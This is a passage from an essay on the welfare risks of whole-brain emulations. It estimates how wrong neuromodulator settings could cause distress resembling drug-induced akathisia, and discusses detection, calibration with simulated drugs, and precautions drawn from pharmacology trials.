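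A connectome is of limited help with this problem because it shows the synapses but gives almost no information about the cells' own channels. *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances* reports that models of the pyloric circuit are more sensitive to changes in these channels than to changes in the synapses.

### How far recordings narrow the choice

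All these circuits are tiny, and larger ones might be easier or harder to pin down. Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025), in *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, give reason for optimism. They built artificial networks to stand in for real brains, then took a copy with the same wiring but different cell properties, such as gain, and trained it to match the activity of a small sample of cells. The copy then predicted the activity of the remaining cells well above chance, including in networks based on two fly circuits. The number of cells they had to record depended on the complexity of the activity, not the size of the network. The method failed without the wiring.

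In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) took the wiring of the fly's visual system and adjusted the unknown parameters until the network could detect motion. They used no neural recordings for the fitting, and the network's predictions agreed with measurements from 26 earlier studies.

Both results suggest that a connectome plus a little extra information can predict activity fairly well. But predicting activity is easier than finding what produces it. In *Partial observation can induce mechanistic mismatches in data-constrained models of neural dynamics*, Qian, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues simulated two circuits that keep a running total of their input. In one, the activity sustains itself, while in the other it passes along a chain of stages and dies out at the end. They fitted a model to 5% of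 the neurons in each circuit, without using the wiring. Both models matched the recordings extremely well, but both had self-sustaining activity, which was wrong for the chain.

A neuromodulator setting is especially easy to get wrong. If an animal's dopamine hardly changes during a recording, researchers can't separate the dopamine level from the strength of the response to it, because the recording shows only their combined effect. Seeing motion also depends little on dopamine, so a network can pass a test of motion vision with almost any dopamine setting. Recordings in which researchers disturb the brain should help more. Sourmpis, Petersen and colleagues found in *Biologically informed cortical models predict optogenetic perturbations* that models with realistic biological constraints predicted the effects of switching neurons on or off with light better than standard networks did.

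Builders could at least find out how much uncertainty remains after fitting. *Training deep neural density estimators to identify mechanistic models of neural dynamics* describes a method for estimating the full range of parameter sets compatible with the data and applies it to 31 parameters of the pyloric circuit. If the compatible dopamine settings ranged from a fifth of normal to five times normal, a team would know that fitting had not made the emulation safe.

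### Self-regulation as a protection

A more serious objection to the estimate is that brains correct many errors by themselves, and an emulation that copied the correcting mechanisms would too. Best, Nijhout and Reed (2009) modelled this for dopamine in *Homeostatic mechanisms in dopamine synthesis and release*. When the dopamine level outside the cells falls, autoreceptors speed up both production and release. With a model of this kind, Nijhout, Best and Reed (2015) found in *Using mathematical models to understand metabolism, genes, and disease* that the level fell by less than 10% until more than 80% of the dopamine neurons had died. Consistent with this, symptoms of Parkinson's disease typically appear only after about that much loss.

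Reuptake explains part of the stability. The background level is C = Km × r / (Vmax − r). If only a fraction s of the neurons survives, release falls to s × r, but the surviving axons also have fewer transporters in total, so the maximum rate of reuptake falls to s × Vmax. The s cancels out, and C stays the same.

Feedback also protects against faults within the neurons. Nijhout and colleagues list variants of the enzyme that turns tyrosine into L-DOPA, with activity ranging from 15% to 150% of normal. They conclude that feedback prevents most such variants from having much effect. An emulation with working feedback might therefore tolerate a fourfold error in that enzyme. If five of the ten settings in the example were levels, and feedback corrected every error in them, k would fall to 5 and P to 2.9%.

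This protection fails if the feedback itself is wrong. When Nijhout and colleagues reduced reuptake in the model, the dopamine level became very sensitive to the number of surviving cells, presumably because more dopamine then left by routes that don't shrink as cells die. Colangelo and colleagues' simulated rat cortex has no autoreceptors. The feedback also doesn't correct gain errors in the receiving cells, because autoreceptors respond to the amount of dopamine, not to its effect on other cells.

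Receiving cells can adjust themselves to keep their activity in range, but this can make things worse. *Activity-dependent compensation of cell size is vulnerable to targeted deletion* (Gorur-Shandilya, Marder and O'Leary, 2020) describes a simulated neuron that uses its average calcium level to adjust all its ion channels together. As the neuron grows, all its channels become sparser in the same proportion, and the feedback restores normal firing. If only some types of channel change, raising or lowering all of them together can't restore the balance between types. The neuron may then settle into silence or constant firing, even though its calcium is back at the target.

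Living flies show something similar. *Ectopic sodium channel expression decreases excitability of Drosophila Kenyon cells* reports that adding an extra sodium channel to the neurons flies use to learn smells made those neurons less excitable instead of more, because they cut back their own sodium channels so far. The flies also learned poorly. In *Dual separable feedback systems govern firing rate homeostasis*, flies without a certain potassium channel protein behaved abnormally, but flies that had the protein with its pore blocked did not. Both groups lost the channel's current, so the harm seems to have come from the way the neurons compensated.

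A wrong neuromodulator setting usually alters some channels and not others, so it resembles the changes that self-regulation handles badly. Self-regulation is still good protection against level errors, but it gives much less reassurance about gain errors, particularly if builders copy only part of it.

### Selecting emulations that behave normally

Builders will also discard models that behave strangely. Linssen and Koene propose judging an emulation by how well it performs on a broad set of skills compared with the original person, and looking for the best performance at a given cost. Such tests would detect an emulation that couldn't concentrate or kept abandoning its tasks.

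How much this lowers the risk depends on how often distress affects behaviour. With the middle values in the example, 9.6% of emulations that run in an organised way are distressed. The experimenter in Bangor noticed restlessness in six of the 20 volunteers on droperidol (30%). If tests caught the same share of distressed emulations and rejected no others, 6.9% of those that passed would still be distressed. Tests that caught 90% would reduce this to about 1%.

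Tests of skill alone are unlikely to be good at detecting distressing settings. A week on amisulpride made volunteers restless without changing how fast or accurately they played a game for money, and a dopamine offset can lower every learned value without changing any choice. Selecting for performance could even favour some errors. In Servan-Schreiber's model, slightly raised gain improved attention, so a team that picked the best-performing emulation might end up with one that has too much noradrenaline. An error that small would probably be harmless, but it shows that the best-performing setting isn't necessarily the most comfortable.

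### Errors too large for organised activity

A very large error might stop the emulation from working at all, and a silent or chaotic network is much less likely to suffer. Four fifths of the circuits that Prinz and colleagues tried failed. But those circuits differed in the synapses and cells that generate the rhythm, whereas neuromodulators mostly adjust circuits that already work.

Animals can often function without a particular neuromodulator. *Transient Dysregulation of Dopamine Signaling in a Developing Drosophila Arousal Circuit* notes that flies whose nervous systems make no dopamine are less easily aroused but keep several complex abilities. *Non-uniform chromosomal SNP density biases sites of meiotic crossovers in Drosophila melanogaster* describes a stock of flies with no detectable brain dopamine that moves about as much as normal flies. *Genetic Disruption of Both Tryptophan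 Hydroxylase Genes Dramatically Reduces Serotonin* reports that mice without the enzymes for making serotonin were viable and had only fairly subtle changes in behaviour. A lack of serotonin isn't always harmless, though. In another line, described in *Generation of a Tph2 Conditional Knockout Mouse Line*, only half of the mice survived past five weeks.

We can't tell from these animals how large U is. *Abnormal anxiety- and depression-like behaviors in mice* reports that mice without serotonin in the brain were less anxious than normal. *Serotonin, genetic variability, behaviour, and psychiatric disorders* reports that other mice, which had 85% to 90% less serotonin, were more anxious and more aggressive. The second group had also lost nearly all their serotonin neurons, which may explain the difference.

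All these animals also grew up without the chemical, so their brains had time to adjust. An emulation would copy a brain that had developed with dopamine and then run it without any. *Targeted Manipulation of Serotonergic Neurotransmission Affects the Escalation of Aggression* reports the closest experiment, in which researchers suddenly silenced the dopamine neurons of adult flies. The flies walked faster, moved almost constantly in a fighting arena, and showed little interest in courting. Despite these large changes, they could still walk and explore. Large neuromodulator errors therefore seem unlikely to shut an emulation down often enough to protect it from distress.

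### No neuromodulators, hand-set values and measured values

The 5.7% estimate is for models whose builders set neuromodulator values by hand. The risk is different for models that leave neuromodulators out, or whose builders measure them in the brain they copy.

A model without neuromodulators has no dopamine or serotonin setting to get wrong, so the calculation doesn't apply. The drug evidence gives no reason to expect distress in such a model, but the risk isn't necessarily zero. The review *Connectomes* describes a simulation built from a connectome as a copy of the wiring that runs in a single state. If the builders fit the synapses to recordings, that is the state the animal was in during the recordings. Large-scale recordings usually require holding the animal's head still, which may be stressful, and the model would have no way to leave the state it was fitted to. Zanichelli and colleagues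 wouldn't count such a model as even a minimal brain emulation, because they require interacting neuromodulator systems with feedback.

Hand-set values are probably the most dangerous, because they give the emulation a dopamine system that can malfunction but no assurance that its settings suit the brain. These values need not represent dopamine explicitly. *Rosetta Stone of Neural Mass Models* (2025) explains that modellers can imitate neuromodulators by adjusting a region's gain or background input, guided by maps of receptors or genes. Such a setting may combine the effects of several chemicals, so it is hard to say how a drug with the same effect would feel.

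Measuring the values in the brain being emulated would help most. If the typical error fell to 1.5-fold, W would be about 1% even with the stricter 2.5-fold limit, and P would fall to 0.6%. This requires measuring both receptor counts and neuromodulator levels, since combining an accurate receptor count with a textbook level could recreate drug withdrawal. Even accurate values would reproduce any distress the donor was already in.

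Models are likely to pass through these stages in order, because adding a dopamine system is easier than measuring one. The risk may therefore rise at first as emulations become more realistic, and fall only once builders can measure what they have added.

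## How such a state could be detected and corrected

Builders could look for distress in an emulation's behaviour, ask it how it feels, or inspect its internal activity. Each method would miss some distressing settings, so builders would need all three. Correcting a setting should be faster than treating a patient's drug-induced distress, because nobody has to wait for a drug to wear off. But what the emulation learned while the setting was wrong, and any changes in its receptors, may persist after the correction.

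### Behaviour, self-report and internal activity

Behaviour is the main outward sign in an animal emulation. It would probably reveal an emulated mouse that avoided company or gave up easily, but it would miss restlessness like that of the amisulpride volunteers, whose performance in their game did not suffer. Hirose and Ashby (2002), in *Immediate Effect of Intravenous Diazepam in Neuroleptic-Induced Acute Akathisia*, note that akathisia comes and goes, and eases when a patient concentrates on a task, so a test of skill might examine an emulation when it is most comfortable. But some of the droperidol volunteers felt worse when they had to perform, so it would be safer to observe the emulation both at work and at rest.

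Observers can also misjudge akathisia by looking for the wrong behaviour. In an interview with The Carlat Report, Michael Poyurovsky recommends a 1975 paper by Theodore Van Putten that includes panic attacks and sexual disinhibition among the rarer expressions of akathisia. Someone who watched only for pacing would miss these, and would mistake patients with pseudoakathisia, who pace without feeling restless, for patients with akathisia.

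Human emulations could tell us if they were distressed. Sandberg told Live Science that we may need a human emulation to find out whether software can suffer, because we could ask it, "Do you feel conscious? And are you in pain?" The second question is probably too narrow, because what people feel on dopamine blockers is mostly not pain, and most of the droperidol volunteers denied any discomfort at the time. Questions about restlessness, dread and loss of interest would work better, especially if the builders asked again after changing the setting, since those volunteers described the state much more fully once it had passed. Self-report would still fail if the emulation was delirious, blamed its distress on its own character, or feared what its builders would do with the answer.

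Builders can record every variable in an emulation, which no doctor can do with a patient. They could see a locus coeruleus that never slows down, or a weak response to reward like the one brain scans showed in the amisulpride volunteers. But no known pattern of activity identifies dread, so this method would miss any distressing state that nobody has recorded in a comparable brain. Sandberg described a cruder check in Ars Technica's *If software looks like a brain and acts like a brain*. He said that activity nothing like the real animal's would show that the simulation isn't close to the original. He finds activity resembling an epileptic seizure more worrying, though he thinks there is probably no consciousness in that case.

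### Calibration with simulated drugs

Builders can read an emulation's dopamine level and receptor strength directly from the program, but they don't know what the values should be. A drug of known effect could provide a standard. No protocol for such a test seems to exist, but it might work as follows:

1. Before the scan, give the donor several doses of a drug and record the responses. For an animal emulation, use other animals of the same species.
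2. Simulate the drug in the emulation by changing what the drug changes, for example by blocking 30%, 50% and 70% of D2 receptors.
3. Compare the two sets of responses, and look for a wrong setting if they differ.

*Acute dose-dependent effects of lysergic acid diethylamide* (Holze, Vizeli and colleagues, 2020) provides a possible template for testing an emulation. Sixteen healthy people each attended six sessions, receiving a placebo, four doses of LSD from 25 to 200 micrograms, and the highest dose again after ketanserin, which blocks 2A receptors. The four doses give a dose-response curve for the emulation to match. Repeating the ketanserin session would test whether the emulation's response depends on 2A receptors, as it should.

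For D2 receptors, the useful quantity is the occupancy at which movement begins to suffer. In Kapur's patients this was 78%, which leaves 22% of the normal signal. If an emulation's receptors respond at g times their proper strength, the same effect should appear at an occupancy of

B = 1 − 0.22/g

The figure is 56% if the receptors respond at half strength and 89% if they respond at double strength. The test could therefore detect receptors that respond too strongly as well as too weakly.

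A blocker alone would miss a level error and a gain error that cancel out. An agonist can separate them. Suppose that the agonist adds an amount A to the neuromodulator's level, so that

effect = sensitivity × (level + A)

The table compares three emulations, with A equal to the normal level.

| Emulation | Level | Sensitivity | Effect without a drug | With half the receptors blocked | With the agonist |
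|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Errors that cancel out | 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Mismatch, as in withdrawal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 |

The second emulation looks correct until it receives the agonist.

Tests with selective drugs would be easier to interpret than tests with LSD. LSD binds to several other serotonin receptors, to dopamine receptors, and to one type each of noradrenaline and histamine receptor, so an emulation could fail an LSD test merely because it lacked some of these. The dose should be one that people tolerate, since otherwise the test might cause distress. Half a milligram or 1 mg of haloperidol might suit, because doses that small changed volunteers' test results without clearly affecting their mood. For a fish emulation, builders could check whether propranolol weakens struggling and prazosin reduces giving up, as they do in real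 larvae. Because people react so differently to the same receptor occupancy, the donor's own responses would be a much better standard than an average.

Passing the test would show that the emulation processes a drug as the original does. It wouldn't show that the emulation feels the drug's effects, because a system that reproduced the same responses but felt nothing would also pass. It also wouldn't prove that the emulation was content before it received the drug. If the donor was depressed, an accurate emulation would match the donor's responses and might be just as unhappy.

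### Undoing the cause

*Ketanserin Reverses the Acute Response to LSD* (Becker, Klaiber and colleagues, 2022) describes the closest human counterpart to correcting a receptor setting. In each of two sessions, 24 healthy people took 100 micrograms of LSD. An hour later they took 40 mg of ketanserin in one session and a placebo in the other, in random order and without knowing which. The effects of LSD lasted 8.5 hours with the placebo and 3.5 hours with ketanserin. Three hours after taking the placebo, people rated the effect of LSD at 80% of the maximum, compared with 9% three hours after ketanserin.

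The concentration of LSD in the blood was the same in both sessions, so ketanserin ended the experience while LSD was still present. Becker and colleagues had considered that the experience might continue despite ketanserin, either because LSD might get trapped in the receptor or because the reactions it starts inside the cell might continue without it. The result suggests that an emulation with overactive 2A receptors would return to normal soon after someone corrected them.

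The trial gives less information about distress, because the volunteers felt little. Their peak fear averaged 9 on a 100-point scale. Total ratings of fear and of "bad drug effect" over the session were lower with ketanserin, but neither difference was significant.

For akathisia, undoing the cause means lowering the antipsychotic dose or switching to another antipsychotic. Guidelines recommend trying this first, but *Comparative Efficacy and Acceptability of Treatment Strategies for Antipsychotic-Induced Akathisia* (Furukawa, Imai and colleagues, 2024) found no randomised trial of either. It still describes both as reasonable, because trials with more than 34,000 participants link higher doses to more akathisia. According to Hirose and Ashby, complete relief can take several days to a week. Some of that delay is presumably the time the drug takes to leave the body, and an emulation would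 not have to wait for that.

### Dulling the distress

Most trials have instead tested adding a second drug to the antipsychotic. NEJM Clinician (2006) describes the largest trial of mirtazapine, a seven-day double-blind study of 90 patients by Poyurovsky's team. Thirteen of the 30 patients on mirtazapine (15 mg a day) responded, compared with nine of 30 on propranolol (up to 40 mg twice a day) and two of 30 on placebo. *Pharmacological management of antipsychotic-induced akathisia* reports that akathisia scores fell by 29% on propranolol, so the typical patient still had most of their symptoms.

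Furukawa and colleagues pooled 19 trials with 661 patients. They estimate that 64% of patients respond to 2A receptor blockers such as mirtazapine, 39% to beta-blockers such as propranolol, and 16% to placebo. They have low confidence in these figures because every trial had at least some risk of bias, and the average trial lasted only six days. But the ranking is plausible, since *Drug Efficacy in the Treatment of Antipsychotic-Induced Akathisia* also estimates a larger benefit from mirtazapine than from propranolol.

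Propranolol can relieve akathisia without removing its cause. *Randomized, double-blind, crossover, placebo-controlled comparison of propranolol and betaxolol* studied 19 patients whose akathisia had improved on propranolol and returned when they switched to placebo. The researchers selected patients for this pattern, so the study can't show how common it is. Procyclidine, which King's team gave to volunteers on haloperidol, and lofexidine, which is used in opioid withdrawal, also relieve distress without restoring the disrupted signal.

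Intravenous diazepam works fastest. Hirose and Ashby gave it to 18 patients with severe akathisia who didn't want to wait for tablets to work. They injected 5 mg every 30 seconds and kept asking about restlessness and distress until both were gone. All 18 patients got complete relief after 10 to 17 mg, given over one to two minutes. The relief lasted at least three hours, but akathisia came back in eight patients within a day, and five of them needed more injections.

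This was an open trial with no placebo group, and 12 of the patients became drowsy, dizzy, unsteady or generally unwell for up to two hours. Hirose and Ashby acknowledge that diazepam may have worked through sedation alone. Even sedation could be worthwhile for an emulation in distress while someone looked for the fault.

| Measure | What it does | How fast it works |
|---|---|---|
| Lower or change the antipsychotic | Reduces the cause | Several days to a week for complete relief |
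| Ketanserin after LSD | Blocks the overstimulated receptor | Noticeable within an hour, nearly complete within three |
| Propranolol for akathisia | Dulls the distress | Several hours to two days before it begins to help |
| Mirtazapine for akathisia | Dulls the distress | Tested over five days or more |
| Intravenous diazepam for akathisia | Dulls the distress | One to two minutes |

Resetting a parameter in an emulation would act on the receptors at once, as ketanserin does, but it wouldn't erase what the emulation had learned. Learned values that a dopamine offset had lowered would recover about as slowly as they fell. If the emulation's receptors had adapted to the wrong level, a sudden reset could cause withdrawal, so it would be safer to change the level in steps. Builders could avoid both problems by restoring a copy saved before the error began. The emulation would lose its memories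 since that point, which Sandberg calls a partial death, though it may be less bad than an ordinary death.

### Sandberg's precautions

Sandberg made his 2014 proposals for emulations in general, not for faulty neuromodulators in particular. His main principle is to treat an emulation like the animal it copies unless there is evidence of a difference. According to IEET's *How much should we care for virtual mice?* (2015), an experiment too painful for a real mouse may therefore be too painful for an emulated one.

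His best-known proposal is to remove pain from emulated animals, either with virtual painkillers or by leaving out the pain system. He told Ars Technica that virtual painkillers could be far better than real ones, because a programmer can delete exactly the signals that correspond to pain. As the article points out, this assumes that pain is an animal's only source of suffering. Akathisia and dread are not pain, and builders couldn't simply delete the systems behind them, because the same dopamine and noradrenaline also support movement and attention.

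Sandberg also wants emulations to have a good quality of life. In a talk reported in Gizmodo's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain inside a computer?*, he asked when to end or store an emulation whose existence is not worth experiencing, or which can't express its wishes. He told Live Science that researchers might be forbidden to switch off a damaged human emulation, and that it is unclear whether they could store it and try to make a better version. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, whose work Sandberg mentioned in the talk, thinks it would be wrong to build conscious software at all, because the first versions would probably have serious deficits and would experience them.

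### Starting in stages

The drug evidence suggests four more precautions, which are inferences rather than published proposals. The first is to start the emulation sedated and wake it gradually. The sedation could reasonably work by lowering noradrenaline or by strengthening the effect of the inhibitory transmitter GABA, as diazepam does. Lowering dopamine would be a poor choice because it could leave the emulation outwardly calm but distressed, like some of the droperidol volunteers.

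Builders should change one setting at a time, so that they know which change caused a reaction. This would miss changes that are distressing only in combination, as haloperidol and MDMA were in some volunteers. Testing the settings in pairs would catch many of these. Ten settings make only 45 pairs, or 180 tests if each setting can go up or down.

Early runs should be short in simulated time as well as real time. Ars Technica notes that emulations could run a million times faster than a brain, and at that speed ten seconds would be nearly four months for the emulation. But a run can be too short to reveal a problem. Droperidol upset people within about an hour, while the student who took AMPT became frightened and depressed only after 28 hours. Builders could start with a few simulated minutes and lengthen the runs as each one goes well.

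Builders should agree in advance when to pause a run. Hirose and Ashby had similar rules for their injections. They would stop when the distress was gone, if a severe side effect appeared, or at 20 mg. Builders might pause an emulation if it asks to stop, repeatedly tries to escape, or has noradrenaline that stays high with nothing to explain it. Pausing the emulation is better than deleting it because it leaves time to find and correct the fault.

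The rules work only if someone checks often enough. If checks are T apart and each has an independent chance d of detecting distress, the distress lasts about T/d on average. If d is 30%, the share of cases that the experimenter in Bangor noticed, the distress would last a little over three hours with hourly checks and more than three days with daily checks. In practice, a check that misses a state once will often miss it again, so alternating between checks of behaviour, self-report and internal activity should work better than repeating any one of them.

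### Hidden faults and wasted effort

Treatments that only dull distress could hide the fault, because a sedated emulation with a wrong dopamine setting might pass for a healthy one. But builders can save a copy of the faulty state before they sedate the emulation, and study the copy's settings without running it. Sedation should then be a stopgap, as diazepam was for Hirose and Ashby's patients, who also had their regular medication adjusted.

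Relieving distress can also spoil an experiment. An emulated mouse without pain or fear would be a poor model of a real mouse, and useless for testing a drug against anxiety. Sandberg's principle allows experiments that need distress, but it would require researchers to justify that distress as they would with live mice. They could still remove distress that the experiment doesn't need, such as akathisia caused by a faulty D2 setting in a study of memory.

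The other objection is that precautions waste effort if emulations feel nothing. Calibration tests and changing one setting at a time would be worthwhile anyway, because a wrong dopamine setting makes the emulation less accurate whether or not it feels anything. Sedation, removing pain and pausing runs are harder to justify on scientific grounds alone. If there is a 10% chance that emulations can feel, the middle estimate of 5.7% falls to about 0.6%, or one distressed design in 175. That risk would justify measures that take little effort, such as stopping rules, particularly for a design that will run in thousands of copies. It wouldn't justify much effort for a model like the current fly simulations, which have no working dopamine system to go wrong.
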